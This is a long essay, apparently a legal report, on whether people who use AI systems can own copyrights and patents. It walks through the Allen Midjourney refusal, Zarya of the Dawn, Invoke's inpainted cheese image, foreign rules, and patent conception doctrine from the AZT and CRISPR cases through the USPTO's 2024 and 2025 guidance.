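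The Office then describes what Midjourney did with three prompts. The prompt "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy" produced four different rabbits. Several had upright ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green ceramic owls with different shapes and eyes. A longer prompt asked for an elderly woman called Raya, as a hologram inside a *Star Trek* spaceship, but the woman in the image was not elderly and the ship was not from *Star Trek*.

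In its instructions, Midjourney advised users to avoid long lists and warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. It also said the system would randomise anything the user left out. The Office argues that if the same words can lead to very different pictures, the person who typed them cannot have determined the expression.

This is good evidence about the prompts in the examples, but none of them is Allen's. He kept his prompts secret, so the Office could not compare his last one with the image it produced. All twelve pitchers in the examples are green and shaped like an owl. Those features came from the user, but they are too general to count as expression. If a prompt were detailed enough, the features shared by every output might be specific enough to qualify.

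The U.S. Copyright Office says there is no sign in the record that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. Each time, he could accept the whole image or reject it and try again. In its 2025 report, the Office compared this to re-rolling dice. A player who rolls more often is more likely to get a six, but has no more control over any single roll. The Office therefore treats the 624 attempts as evidence against Allen, because they suggest he had to wait for Midjourney to produce something he liked.

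The number alone doesn't prove this, since a novelist may also write dozens of drafts. But each new draft keeps the words the novelist wants, whereas a new prompt usually gave Allen a new picture. The Office's account of his choices is slightly too simple, because Allen also used a Midjourney feature that takes a chosen image and generates four more with a similar style and composition. His choice influenced those images, although nothing in the record suggests that he could specify which parts to keep and how to change the rest.

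### Cameras, chance and minimal creativity

Allen's replies rely heavily on a comparison with photography. He argues that he used Midjourney to give visible form to a mental image, just as Sarony used a camera. The phrase "with the aid of a machine or device" in the Copyright Act describes how people can perceive or copy an existing work, but Allen reads it as permission to create works with machines. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, he complains of a double standard in which photographers get copyright even when the camera produces something unexpected, but AI users do not. In the August 2025 motion summarised in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he accuses the Office of trying to "police a creator's methods".

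This argument has some force, since modern phones set the focus, exposure and colour automatically, and a casual snapshot can involve far less thought than Allen put into his picture. But the person taking the snapshot decides where to stand, where to point the phone and when to press the button, and these decisions largely fix the composition. Allen worked much harder on his prompts, but they fixed much less, and the extra work does not count under *Feist*.

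Allen also compares himself to a film director who asks a cameraman for take after take. He notes that the world record for one scene with dialogue is 148 takes, and says that a director who needed 624 would probably replace the cameraman as incompetent or unwilling to understand. The comparison does little to help him, because if Midjourney was like a cameraman who kept getting the shot wrong, Allen did not have much control over it.

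He argues that accidents are common in art and have never prevented copyright. Jackson Pollock could not control exactly where each drop of paint would land, but he was still the author of his paintings. The Office agrees that chance alone does not rule out copyright. Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the depth of texture and the placement of each addition, and he carried out these choices with his own body. The randomness in Midjourney matters to the Office only because it affects nearly everything in the image, from the subject's appearance to the lighting.

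Photographers do not own everything in their pictures either. Allen cites *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, a case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his back. The appeals court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, the items they carried or the church behind them under a blue sky, because the photographer had captured these elements but not created them.

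Allen argues that an image good enough to win a state art competition must exceed the very low standard for creativity in *Feist*. The U.S. Copyright Office answers that it refused registration because Allen had not determined most of the expression, and that it never called the image uncreative. Allen also says in his motion that "at least some" of the work reflects his creative decisions. If that is right, he can have copyright in that part, but this is roughly what the examiner offered him in 2022.

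The Office's manual for examiners repeats a question from 1965, when the head of the Office asked whether the computer was "merely" an assisting instrument or whether the traditional elements of authorship were "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". Allen argues from this wording that a machine must have done both before the Office can refuse registration, and that he did the conceiving. This is a fair reading, because the sentence does not cover a person who conceives a picture and has a machine carry it out. The Office, however, holds that an author must both conceive and execute the expressive elements.

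However, the manual is not law, and under CCNV, the author is the person who turns an idea into expression. To benefit from his reading, Allen would still have to show that he had conceived the details of the image, not only its theme. He could then argue, like the man with the maps, that the machine merely transcribed them. But by his own account, the system repeatedly failed to follow his instructions.

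### Becoming the author of an accident

Allen also relies on *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about mezzotints (prints made from engraved metal plates) of old paintings that were out of copyright. A federal appeals court held that the prints differed enough from the paintings to have their own copyrights, and added that this would be true even if the differences were accidental. An engraver's bad eyesight, or a shock from a clap of thunder, might change a line, the court said, and "the 'author' may adopt it as his and copyright it". Allen argues that an artist can likewise adopt what Midjourney produces.

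The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the remark about thunder was not part of the decision, since the engravers had not been trying to make exact copies, and that Allen misunderstands it. An engraver who flinches at thunder still makes the mark himself, with the tool in his hand, on a plate he was already engraving. The court meant that an author's own expression can be unintentional, not that people can make expression from elsewhere their own by approving of it.

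Other writers have reached the same conclusion. The law professor Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo argue that if adoption alone were enough, the law would name the wrong person as author and in effect give adopters rights in ideas. Daniel Gervais, another law professor, imagines going into a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance. He may find one, but that does not make him its author. Allen himself accepts that picking one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

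He reasonably replies to the gallery example that the picture was there before Gervais walked in, whereas Midjourney would not have produced this image without Allen's prompt. He also points out that photographers may take hundreds of pictures and keep only one. But each of those pictures already reflects the photographer's decisions about where to point the camera and when to press the shutter, so choosing the best one adds to a contribution the photographer has already made.

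A person can therefore become the author of an accident by accepting it, if it happened in expression they were already shaping. With an AI system, that condition again raises the question of control. The Office quotes the Kernochan Center's view that the author must be able to "constrain or channel" what the program does. Allen's prompts did so to some extent, since the image showed an opera and not a sea battle, but the adoption argument gives no reason to think this was enough.

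### Models that edit an image step by step

The U.S. Copyright Office says in a footnote that Allen's case does not concern newer models, released in early 2025, that let users edit an image repeatedly in plain English. The Office had published its finding on prompts that January, so the finding is a poor guide to how much control these models give users.

Suppose Allen made his picture again with one of them. He asks for three singers in front of a round window, then tells the model to move the left singer behind the others, turn her white dress dark red and make the window smaller. The model makes these changes and keeps most of the picture as it was. Two of the government's arguments would then be much weaker. His earlier instructions would still affect the picture, so he would not be re-rolling the dice, and he would no longer have to accept or reject the whole image. Each successful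 edit would also reduce the number of pictures that could satisfy his instructions.

The comparison with a commissioned artist would still apply. In *Geshwind v. Garrick* (1990), a court held that a producer who had made suggestions and asked for changes to the details of an animated clip was not its author, because he had not materially constrained the animator's work. A request for a dark red dress leaves its cut, its folds and how the light falls on it to the model. But if Allen decided where each singer stood and the model placed them there, he determined an arrangement of figures, which is the kind of decision the Supreme Court credited to Sarony.

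Under the present test, Allen would probably have copyright in the arrangement, if it was creative enough, but not in the faces or the folds of the dresses. His copyright would cover more of the image if he specified more of it. No particular number of edits would be enough, because an edit counts only for the expression it determines. He would also need evidence, such as a saved sequence of instructions and images that could show which changes he had asked for and whether the model had made them. An examiner has little reason to credit an artist who keeps his prompts secret with anything.

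Better models will not always give users more control. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that systems that automatically improve a user's prompt may reduce that control. A model that turns "three singers and a window" into a beautiful, elaborate scene is more useful to most people, but it leaves the user fewer of the expressive decisions.

A newer legal dispute concerns who, if anyone, owns Tung Tung Sahur, a character that looks like a cartoon stick and belongs to "Italian brainrot", a family of absurd internet memes. Brumfiel (2026), in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, reports that creating the character took seven prompts in an AI image generator. If those prompts included precise edits that the system followed, the person who wrote them could still have determined more of the character's expression than Allen did of his opera scene with 624 prompts.

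## Copyright: choosing, arranging and editing machine output

Copyright law protects the parts of a work that a person authored and leaves the rest free for anyone to copy. A film with AI-generated special effects still has a copyright, although nobody owns the effects by themselves. Works that contain AI material can therefore often qualify for copyright, even though prompts alone are not enough. The U.S. Copyright Office had registered hundreds of such works by January 2025 and thousands by January 2026.

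This approach is older than generative AI. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) cites a 1997 appeals court decision about a book of messages that supposedly came from spiritual beings. The people who selected and arranged the messages could have a copyright in the compilation, but not in the messages themselves.

### Three ways to own part of an output

The U.S. Copyright Office accepts three kinds of human contribution to a work that includes AI output:

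- A person gives the system something they made themselves, such as a drawing, and it is still perceptible in the output.
- A person selects or arranges AI-generated material creatively.
- A person modifies AI-generated material, and the changes are creative enough to count as authorship.

The artist Kris Kashtanova made *Rose Enigma* in this way, drawing a mask-like face with rosebuds by hand and giving the drawing to an AI system with a prompt for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman". The system added realistic skin, depth and lighting but kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, the arrangement of the stems and the shape of the four leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed what the system had added, and the Office registered the rest in March 2023. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025) recommends that future applicants note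 how this disclaimer was worded.

Supplying an original picture does not always make the output eligible for copyright registration. The creator of an image called *Suryast* gave an AI app his own photograph and told it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The US Copyright Office refused to register the result in December 2023 because the photograph was not clearly visible in it and he had not controlled how the app changed the photograph. He kept any copyright he had in the photograph itself. India's copyright office had registered the same image in 2020 with the app as co-author, but issued a notice withdrawing the registration a year later.

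The Copyright Office generally wants an arrangement to have more than two or three elements, because combining so few involves little creativity. It judges modifications by the standard it would apply to changes in an older work. It sets no minimum percentage of human material in either case.

### *Zarya of the Dawn*

Kashtanova had earlier written the text of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and generated its pictures with Midjourney. The application did not mention AI, so the Office registered the whole book. It asked for more information after Kashtanova announced the registration on social media. In February 2023 it cancelled the certificate and issued a narrower one.

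The new registration covers the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text and pictures, according to Nixon Peabody's *US Copyright Office limits registration for AI-created Zarya of the Dawn* (2023). Kashtanova had decided which pictures to include and where to put them on each page. The registration does not cover any individual picture, so putting a single picture of Zarya on a T-shirt probably would not infringe the copyright, although reprinting the book would.

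Kashtanova also claimed copyright in some pictures because of edits they had made in Photoshop. One set of edits changed Zarya's lips and mouth, and Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright* reports that the Office found these changes "too minor and imperceptible". Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* explains that the Office made no decision about another picture because it did not have the unedited version. An artist who throws away the original output may therefore be unable to prove a contribution that would have qualified for copyright.

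### Disclaiming the machine's part

A month after the *Zarya* decision, the Office told applicants to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim if there is more than a trivial amount. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), a public webinar, sets out the test for this. Applicants must disclaim an AI-generated part if it would have been creative enough for its own copyright had a person made it. The low standard from *Feist* therefore applies to both the person's contribution and the machine's.

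The officials gave these examples, all invented:

- A television producer uses AI to blur faces and licence plates. There is nothing to disclaim.
- An illustrator draws a car and a deer, and AI generates the forest around them. The illustrator must disclaim the forest, but would not have to disclaim a change of background colour.
- An author gets stuck on a rhyme six or seven times while writing a children's book, and has AI write two lines each time. He must disclaim those lines and can register everything else.
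- A novelist asks AI for character names, plot points and sample dialogue, then writes the whole book herself without using any of the AI's text. There is nothing to disclaim, because copyright does not protect the ideas she took.

When an audience member asked for an exact threshold, Robert Kasunic, who directs registration policy, said the Office could not give a number of words, pixels or notes. The disclaimer can be as brief as "Some text generated by AI", and applicants do not have to show where the machine's sentences are.

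Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* objects that the Office has not explained why some automatic editing tools count as mere assistance. A tool that removes a passer-by from a photograph has to invent whatever was behind them, which looks like an expressive choice. The webinar's test gives a partial answer, because it depends on the result and not on how the tool works. The photographer need not disclaim a patch of plain sky, which would not earn a human retoucher a copyright, but might have to disclaim a detailed shopfront, which could.

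An applicant who does not disclose AI material may lose the benefit of registration. The Office can cancel the certificate, and a court can disregard it if the applicant knowingly gave false information that affected the decision. But the Office mostly relies on what applicants tell it. It found out about the AI in *Zarya* and in Allen's picture only through publicity, and applicants whose work gets no publicity are much less likely to face questions. The thousands of registrations therefore do not show how often applicants fail to disclose AI material.

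### *A Single Piece of American Cheese*

Kent Keirsey is the chief executive of Invoke, which sells AI image software. Invoke (2025) says it made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* to test how much protection an artist could get for work made with its product. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) describes the eventual registration as an advertisement as much as a legal development.

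Keirsey started with an image generated from a prompt and edited it by inpainting, in which the user marks a region and the model regenerates only that region. He chose where to inpaint and picked from several results. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports that he made roughly 35 such edits. The finished picture shows a face made of coloured glass, with a third eye and a half-melted slice of cheese on its head.

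The Office refused the application in August 2024 for lack of human authorship. Invoke responded with a time-lapse video of the whole process and an explanation of what Keirsey had done. The Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, not the parts themselves, so a competitor could reuse the slice of cheese elsewhere but could not copy the whole picture.

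The Office had registered an AI image, *Rose Enigma*, almost two years earlier, but this one was unusual because every part of the picture came from a model.

Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, points out that the edits took only ten minutes and that the picture looks much the same afterward. The time spent is irrelevant under *Feist*. The similarity is a better objection, because the Office had rejected Kashtanova's edits to Zarya's mouth as imperceptible. But Kashtanova's claim depended on a small change to one face, whereas Invoke was claiming the combination of many parts.

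The Office does not regard picking one finished output as creative, but picking 35 times can be, because Keirsey's choices accumulated in one picture, whereas Allen's 624 prompts mostly produced new pictures. If Keirsey had had only two candidates for each of 35 regions, he could have made more than 34 billion different composites, and his choices would have decided which of them existed. The number shows how much room he had, but it does not prove that he was creative, because he could have chosen at random.

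*AI-generated image received copyright registration based on "selection, coordination, and arrangement"* (2025), a post on the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, welcomes the registration but calls the Office's distinction between prompts and inpainting false, because inpainting also uses prompts. This criticism is right about the content of each region, where the model still determines how the cheese looks. But the user marks the region by hand, so its position and size do not depend on how the model interprets a sentence. If a model can reliably put the cheese where a written instruction specifies, there is little reason to treat the two methods differently.

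### Thresholds in other countries

South Korea's approach is close to the American one. Its 2023 guide says that only the parts of an AI output that a person changes can have copyright, and that a creative arrangement can qualify as a compilation. An AI-generated film, *AI Suro's Wife*, reportedly gained registration there in December 2023 because of how people had edited it.

A Chinese court has given more weight to prompting. In *Li v. Liu*, a 2023 ruling on a picture made with Stable Diffusion, the Beijing Internet Court treated the user's prompts and adjustments as evidence that the picture came from his "intellectual achievements", according to the U.S. Copyright Office. On that reasoning, Allen would have had a stronger case there than in Colorado.

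*Li v. Liu* does not bind other Chinese courts, and later rulings have been stricter. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect Midjourney images of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the designer had not shown that she made original choices about their expression. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had decided *Li v. Liu*, rejected a claim to an AI-generated picture because the claimant could not produce records of making it. Chinese users may still become authors through prompting, but they need evidence of what they contributed.

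In the European Union, a work must be its "author's own intellectual creation", a standard the EU's Court of Justice applied to newspaper extracts in *Infopaq* (2009). In *Painer* (2011), the court explained that a portrait photograph can meet this standard through the photographer's free and creative choices of background, pose, lighting, framing and angle, which give the picture a personal touch. Much the same choices made Sarony the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde.

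In a 2024 policy questionnaire, EU governments shared the view that AI output may qualify for copyright "only if the human input in [the] creative process was significant", and most saw no need for new protection. "Significant" sounds more demanding than the minimal creativity required in *Feist*, but the governments did not define it, and their shared view is not a legal test. US and EU law both look for a person's creative choices in the work itself, so *Zarya* would probably get a similar result in Europe.

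The British rule on computer-generated works treats whoever made the arrangements for creating the work as its author, and requires no human expression. Protection lasts fifty years from when the work was made. Thaler would have a plausible claim to "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" under this rule, because he built and ran the machine. With Midjourney it is harder to say who made the arrangements, because Allen typed the prompts but the company built and trained the model and ran the computers.

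The British government reviewed the rule in 2022 and kept it, because it was unclear whether removing it would encourage or discourage innovation. In December 2024 it reopened the question in a consultation, saying it intended to remove the protection unless respondents provided enough evidence of its benefits. Hong Kong, India and New Zealand have similar rules, and how they apply to generative AI is equally unclear.

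### A text revised fifty times

The comic book and the cheese picture have parts that an examiner can point to. A text that a person and a model have repeatedly rewritten is a harder case. Suppose a person drafts a 2,000-word short story, and then the model and the person take turns revising it, for a total of fifty revisions.

A person who takes turns with a model on a draft contributes expression when they rewrite sentences themselves, but under the Office's view of prompts they gain no copyright by only telling the model to make the ending sadder or the dialogue quicker. Some products, such as ChatGPT with its "canvas" feature, let users either edit a draft directly or highlight a passage and ask the model to change it.

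If the person rewrites directly and each revision replaces a random tenth of the words, only about ten words of the first draft would survive fifty revisions. Roughly half the final words would be the person's and half the model's, scattered through every paragraph. Real revisions usually replace whole phrases or sentences, so the two would be less finely mixed, but most paragraphs would still contain both.

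The Office says it first considers whether the human authorship can be distinguished from the machine's output, and then whether it is creative enough. Saving every version would make the first step easy, since software can compare the versions and show who added each word. The second step is harder because copyright does not protect short phrases, and a person may have written half the story in pieces that are each too short to be protected.

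One of the webinar's examples is a novel of messages between a human and an AI system. The author wrote the human's messages and revised some of the AI's. He can register his own text and his "revisions and modifications to AI generated text", without listing each revision. The person in the fifty-turn case could still make the same kind of claim, and could add the selection and arrangement of scenes if they had chosen and arranged the scenes themselves.

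Their first draft could also protect them, even though almost none of its words remain. In an example from the webinar, an author writes a book in Spanish and has AI translate it into English. Officials said she should register the Spanish version, because anyone who unlawfully copies the translation will necessarily infringe the original as well. The translation keeps the original's order of events, the detail of its scenes and what the characters say. If the short story kept these elements through fifty revisions, someone who copied the final version could infringe the first draft, but the draft would be of little help if the model had replaced the plot by the twentieth turn.

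Mukherjee and Chang are right that a log cannot show where an idea came from, but this often does not matter for copyright. If the model suggests comparing a harbour to a sleeping animal and the person writes the sentence, the expression is the person's. The log is less helpful if the model proposes a detailed sequence of scenes and the person writes it up in new words, because a plot that is detailed enough can itself be expression. Kasunic declined to say where a storyline stops being an idea, and quoted Judge Learned Hand's remark that nobody could ever draw that line.

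Registration mostly avoids the need to separate the person's text from the AI's. The applicant can claim "some text" and disclaim "some text generated by AI". A court has to separate the two only if someone copies part of the story and the author sues, and then only in the copied part. That is easy if the part is a page the person wrote in the last revision, but if it is a paragraph that the person and the AI both reworked a dozen times, the court would have to go through the versions.

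Without the saved versions, the contributions may be impossible to separate. When the Office first turned down Allen's picture, it called his and Midjourney's contributions "inextricably merged, inseparable", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Registration to Award-Winning Work Made with Midjourney* (2023). It later accepted that his Photoshop edits could qualify, and it had the unedited image to compare with the finished one. A writer who has only the fiftieth version has no earlier version to compare it with. Some scholars would stop tracing who contributed what in such cases.

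## Patents: conceiving the invention

Patent law treats the person who conceived an invention as its inventor. An engineer can therefore let an AI system draft her whole patent application and still be the inventor, if the idea was hers. Conception happens in a person's mind, so courts have to reconstruct it from notebooks, letters and drafts.

### What an inventor must have in mind

A patent ends with one or more claims, which are numbered sentences defining what the owner can stop others from doing. Lawyers call each requirement in a claim a limitation. One of the patents on the AIDS drug AZT, for example, claims a method of treating a human who has AIDS by giving an effective amount of AZT by mouth. The patient, the disease, the drug, the amount and the route are all limitations, so the claim does not describe injecting AZT.

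Courts usually take the definition of conception from the Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), though the wording goes back to a treatise of 1890. The inventor's idea must meet three conditions:

- It must be a specific, settled solution to the problem. For a new chemical compound, the inventor must know its structure and a working method of making it. Knowing only what the compound should do is not enough.
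- It must cover every limitation of the claim. If a claim requires a steel spring and the inventor had only thought of "something elastic", she had not conceived what she claims.
- It must leave only work that takes ordinary skill. In a line from the treatise that Foley & Lardner quotes, what remains must belong to "the department of construction, not creation".

The inventor does not have to know that the invention will work, and her reasons for choosing it are irrelevant. But if someone disputes her account of conceiving it, she needs evidence beyond her own word, preferably a document from the time that describes the idea in detail.

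### AZT and the scientists who tested it

In mid-1984, scientists discovered that a retrovirus, now called HIV, causes AIDS. The drug company Burroughs Wellcome began looking for a treatment by testing compounds on two mouse retroviruses. On 29 October, Janet Rideout, one of its scientists, chose AZT and several other compounds for these tests. Her colleague Martha St. Clair found that AZT was highly active against both viruses at low concentrations, and in December the company's scientists met to discuss patenting it as a treatment for AIDS.

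The company's scientists had not yet tested AZT on HIV. Samuel Broder's team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) could, because they worked with the live virus and had developed a line of human cells for testing drugs against it. On 4 February 1985, the company sent Broder a sample of AZT labelled only "Compound S". By 6 February, it had drafted a patent application that described how to treat HIV patients with AZT. Later that month, Broder's colleague Mitsuya found that Compound S worked against HIV, and Broder telephoned the company to tell it. The company eventually obtained six US patents, all naming five of its own scientists as inventors and nobody from the NIH.

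In 1991, Barr Laboratories applied to sell a generic version. It argued that Broder and Mitsuya were co-inventors, that the US government should own their share of the patents, and that the government had given Barr a licence. Novopharm, another generic manufacturer, argued that the patents were invalid because they left out the NIH scientists. Both companies said that nobody could conceive a treatment in such an unpredictable field without a reasonable expectation that it would work, and that only the NIH tests had provided that expectation.

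The Federal Circuit rejected this argument and upheld five of the patents. The draft application named the compound and the disease, and explained how to prepare the drug and give it to patients. Its doses matched those that regulators later approved. Barr and Novopharm conceded that a skilled person could have followed it. The company's scientists had therefore completed their idea before the NIH results arrived, and the NIH tests were part of the reduction to practice. The judges acknowledged that Broder and Mitsuya had used considerable skill and were more than a "pair of hands", but testing an idea that was already complete did not make them inventors.

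The sixth patent claimed the use of AZT to increase the number of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. Broder and another NIH scientist, Robert Yarchoan, had seen this increase in a trial with patients in 1985. Burroughs Wellcome said the increase followed inevitably from treating the infection. The court replied that the named inventors must actually have had the increase in mind, and it was not enough that a skilled person could have thought of it. Broder had testified that before the 1985 trial nobody knew whether T-cells could recover, so the judges sent the question back to the lower court.

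Judge Alan Lourie dissented on this point. He compared the majority's approach to calling pain relief with aspirin one invention and the triggering of aspirin's pain-relieving mechanism another. He is right that the patient takes the same pill either way. But if a company claims a particular effect in a separate patent, the rule that conception must cover every limitation applies to that effect too.

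### How complete the idea must be

A more recent dispute concerns CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool in which a guide molecule directs a protein to cut DNA at a particular place. Two groups each claimed to have been first to invent a version that uses a single guide molecule and works in eukaryotic cells, such as those of plants and animals. One group included the University of California and the scientist Emmanuelle Charpentier, and the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, led the other.

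The California group relied on a witnessed notebook page of 1 March 2012, which contained a labelled sketch of the components with the words "target DNA in mammalian cell". The Broad group had a working system by 5 October 2012. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO's tribunal, first ruled for Broad, largely because the California scientists had expressed doubts about their own experiments.

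The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside in May 2025. Noonan (2025), a commentator on biotechnology patents, explains that the judges held that the board had wrongly required the scientists to know their invention would work. The scientists needed more than a general hope, but less than certainty. The board should also have asked whether routine methods could turn the sketch into a working system, and whether other people had succeeded with it.

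In March 2026, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board reconsidered the evidence and again favoured Broad (*Decision on Priority*, 2026). According to Knobbe Martens' *One Battle After Another*, the board concluded that the California scientists' idea was not yet definite and permanent because they had kept making substantive changes to their system. Noonan's *The Decision on Priority* (2026) notes that the board held no oral hearing before reaching the same result, despite the court's sharply worded opinion.

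Commentators still disagree about how to use other people's success as evidence. The law professor Jacob Sherkow argues in *A "Bare Hope of A Result"* (2025) that the court's ruling is in tension with the doctrine of conception. In an exchange reported in Shapiro's *Federal Circuit CRISPR Patent Remand Ignites 'Conception' Debate*, Noonan defended the court's view that others' successes are relevant. Sherkow replied that if other people got a doubtful idea to work, "maybe others invented your invention".

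The same problem arises if a person gives an unfinished plan to an AI system. If the system only carries out routine steps, the plan counts as complete and its writer is the inventor. If the system has to solve the difficult part, the plan was only a goal. This distinction may shift as AI improves, because work that once took exceptional skill can become routine for anyone with a good model. A sketchier plan might then meet the third condition, although it would still have to contain a specific solution. The invention might also become harder to patent, since the law does not protect what would be obvious to a skilled person.

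### The US guidance of 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, the USPTO (2024) published guidance on AI-assisted inventions that asked whether a person had made a significant contribution. It borrowed three factors from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about joint inventors. To qualify, a person must:

- play a significant part in conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice;
- add something whose quality is more than trivial next to the invention as a whole;
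- do more than tell the real inventors what people in the field already know.

The first factor mentions reduction to practice, but the USPTO explained that this refers only to unusual cases in which an inventor cannot establish conception until an experiment succeeds. Building or testing someone else's complete idea does not meet the factor.

Courts use the Pannu factors to decide which members of a team are inventors. The USPTO applied them to a person working alone with an AI system, and required that person to contribute significantly to every claim. It acknowledged that an AI system may perform acts that would make a human an inventor. In effect, examiners were to judge the person's contribution as if the system were another member of a team, although it could not be listed as an inventor.

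The guidance gave some principles but no bright-line test. Presenting a problem to an AI system is not enough to make someone an inventor, though constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. A person may also be an inventor if they make a significant contribution to the system's output, or if they design or train a system to solve a specific problem. Owning or overseeing the system is not enough by itself.

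In November 2025, the USPTO withdrew its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions. Its new guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. The Pannu factors now apply only to joint inventorship between people. A person who works alone with an AI system must meet the ordinary test of conception, which is whether they "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention". Carlton Fields' *USPTO AI Inventorship Guidance Charts New Path Forward for AI-Assisted Inventions* points out that the new guidance, unlike the old, rejects the idea that AI can perform conception.

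The 2024 test was based on how much a person added to the invention, while the 2025 test is based on whether they had the complete idea. The USPTO does not say how much of that idea must have come from them. Suppose a chemist devises the electrodes for a new battery, a model proposes the electrolyte, and she recognises that the combination will work. She would probably have been an inventor under the 2024 guidance because her contribution was significant. Under the 2025 guidance, she is an inventor if knowing and understanding the whole design is enough, but not if every part of the idea must have originated with her.

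The USPTO probably means something between these two positions. It cites older cases in which inventors could use "the services, ideas, and aid of others", including one about Samuel Morse, who took scientists' advice on his telegraph. The chemist could rely on these cases because she combined the model's suggestion with her own work. They are less helpful to someone who received the entire battery design from a model. A court that lets some but not all of the idea come from a model will have to decide how much to allow, which is close to the question the USPTO had used the Pannu factors to answer.

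Cooley's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) describes the 2024 test as a heightened standard and the 2025 test as a return to the traditional one. That description is true only if a person can conceive an invention by understanding what a model has produced. Cooley also says that the human must contribute intellectually to at least one element of a claim, which is looser than the guidance's requirement that the human know every element.

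Comparing AI models to laboratory equipment does not settle whether the researcher conceived the invention either. A researcher has to interpret what a microscope shows her, but a model can give her the interpretation and a design based on it. The USPTO calls AI systems tools even though it accepts that they can "generate ideas".

When two people work with a model, the Pannu factors can determine whether each of them contributed enough to be a joint inventor, but the guidance does not explain what happens if the model supplied a part that neither of them thought of.

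### Reading a complete solution

Suppose an engineer asks a model to design a water valve that will not freeze shut. The model returns a full design, with dimensions and materials. She understands it and could have a workshop build it that afternoon.

There is a good argument that she has conceived the valve. Her idea is specific, it covers every limitation she might claim, and building it requires only ordinary skill. If the USPTO is right that a model cannot conceive anything, nobody had the idea in mind before she did.

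The law on accidental inventions also helps the engineer. Courts have held that conception requires someone to recognise and appreciate the invention, so an "unrecognized accidental creation" does not count. A chemist who spills one liquid into another and notices that they have formed a strong glue can conceive the glue at that moment, although she never planned to make it. The Patent Act's definition of an inventor includes the words "invented or discovered", so the engineer could also argue that she discovered the valve in the model's output. The Swiss court that considered DABUS took a similar view of recognition.

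The doctrine of derivation stops people from patenting ideas they took from someone else. A challenger must show that another person conceived the invention first and communicated it to the person claiming it. In the CRISPR dispute, the California group also alleged derivation, but its claim failed because it had not shown that it conceived the invention before Broad, according to Morrison Foerster's *The PTAB Reaffirms Priority Decision for CRISPR IP*. On this argument, if a model cannot conceive an invention, nobody can derive one from it, so the doctrine would not prevent a person from patenting what the model produced.

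The opposing argument starts with the definition, which refers to the "formation" of an idea in the inventor's mind. The idea formed in the engineer's mind only in the sense that she learned it. The inventor's oath also calls for an "original" inventor. If a colleague had emailed her the same design, she would have understood it equally well but would not have been the inventor. That may be because the colleague had a prior claim, but it may also be because the engineer did not come up with the valve, which is just as true when the design comes from a model.

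Recognising an invention may also be necessary to count as its inventor without being sufficient. In 2024, the USPTO said that a person who merely recognises and appreciates an AI system's output as an invention is not necessarily an inventor, particularly if the output's properties and usefulness are apparent to a skilled person. The USPTO has since withdrawn this statement, but the court decisions behind it still stand. The chemist who spilled the liquids had to realise for herself that the result was a useful glue, whereas the engineer asked for a valve that would not freeze and the model's output identified the design as one.

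A rule about plants in the 2025 guidance supports the same conclusion. To patent a new variety, a person must have contributed to its creation, recognised that it was unique, and reproduced it. The USPTO says this also applies to plants invented with AI assistance. The rule comes from a separate section of the Patent Act, so it does not decide the engineer's case. But it would be odd if only recognising a new valve were enough to patent it when only recognising a new rose is not.

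The disagreement is over the purpose of the derivation doctrine. If it only settles disputes between rival inventors, the engineer can patent the valve because she has no rival. If it reflects a broader requirement that an inventor be the source of the idea, nobody can. The broader view better fits the word "original" and the aim of rewarding human ingenuity, while the narrower one fits the USPTO's account of what an examiner should ask. Neither view requires the engineer to know why the valve works, since an inventor's reasons are irrelevant to conception. But Mondaq's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance With New Guidance* predicts that opponents in court will argue that some named inventors did not truly understand what they claim to have conceived.

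### A hundred protein designs

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design proteins that bind to chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, and about 11% of the designs bound in the laboratory. Suppose a scientist picks a protein involved in a disease and asks such a system for binders. She receives 100 designs, has a laboratory make them all, tests them and finds that 11 bind. She wants to patent one of the 11.

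When she typed her request, she had a target and a goal but had not conceived a protein. In *Amgen v. Chugai*, a 1991 case, the Federal Circuit held that scientists had not conceived a gene when they knew what it did but did not yet know its sequence. "A protein that binds to this target" likewise describes what the protein does without giving its sequence.

Each design specified a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and laboratories can routinely make a protein from its sequence. Under the reasoning in *Burroughs Wellcome*, each design could therefore be a complete idea before anyone tested it. A given design had only about a one in nine chance of binding, but that would not matter, because an inventor need not know that the invention will work.

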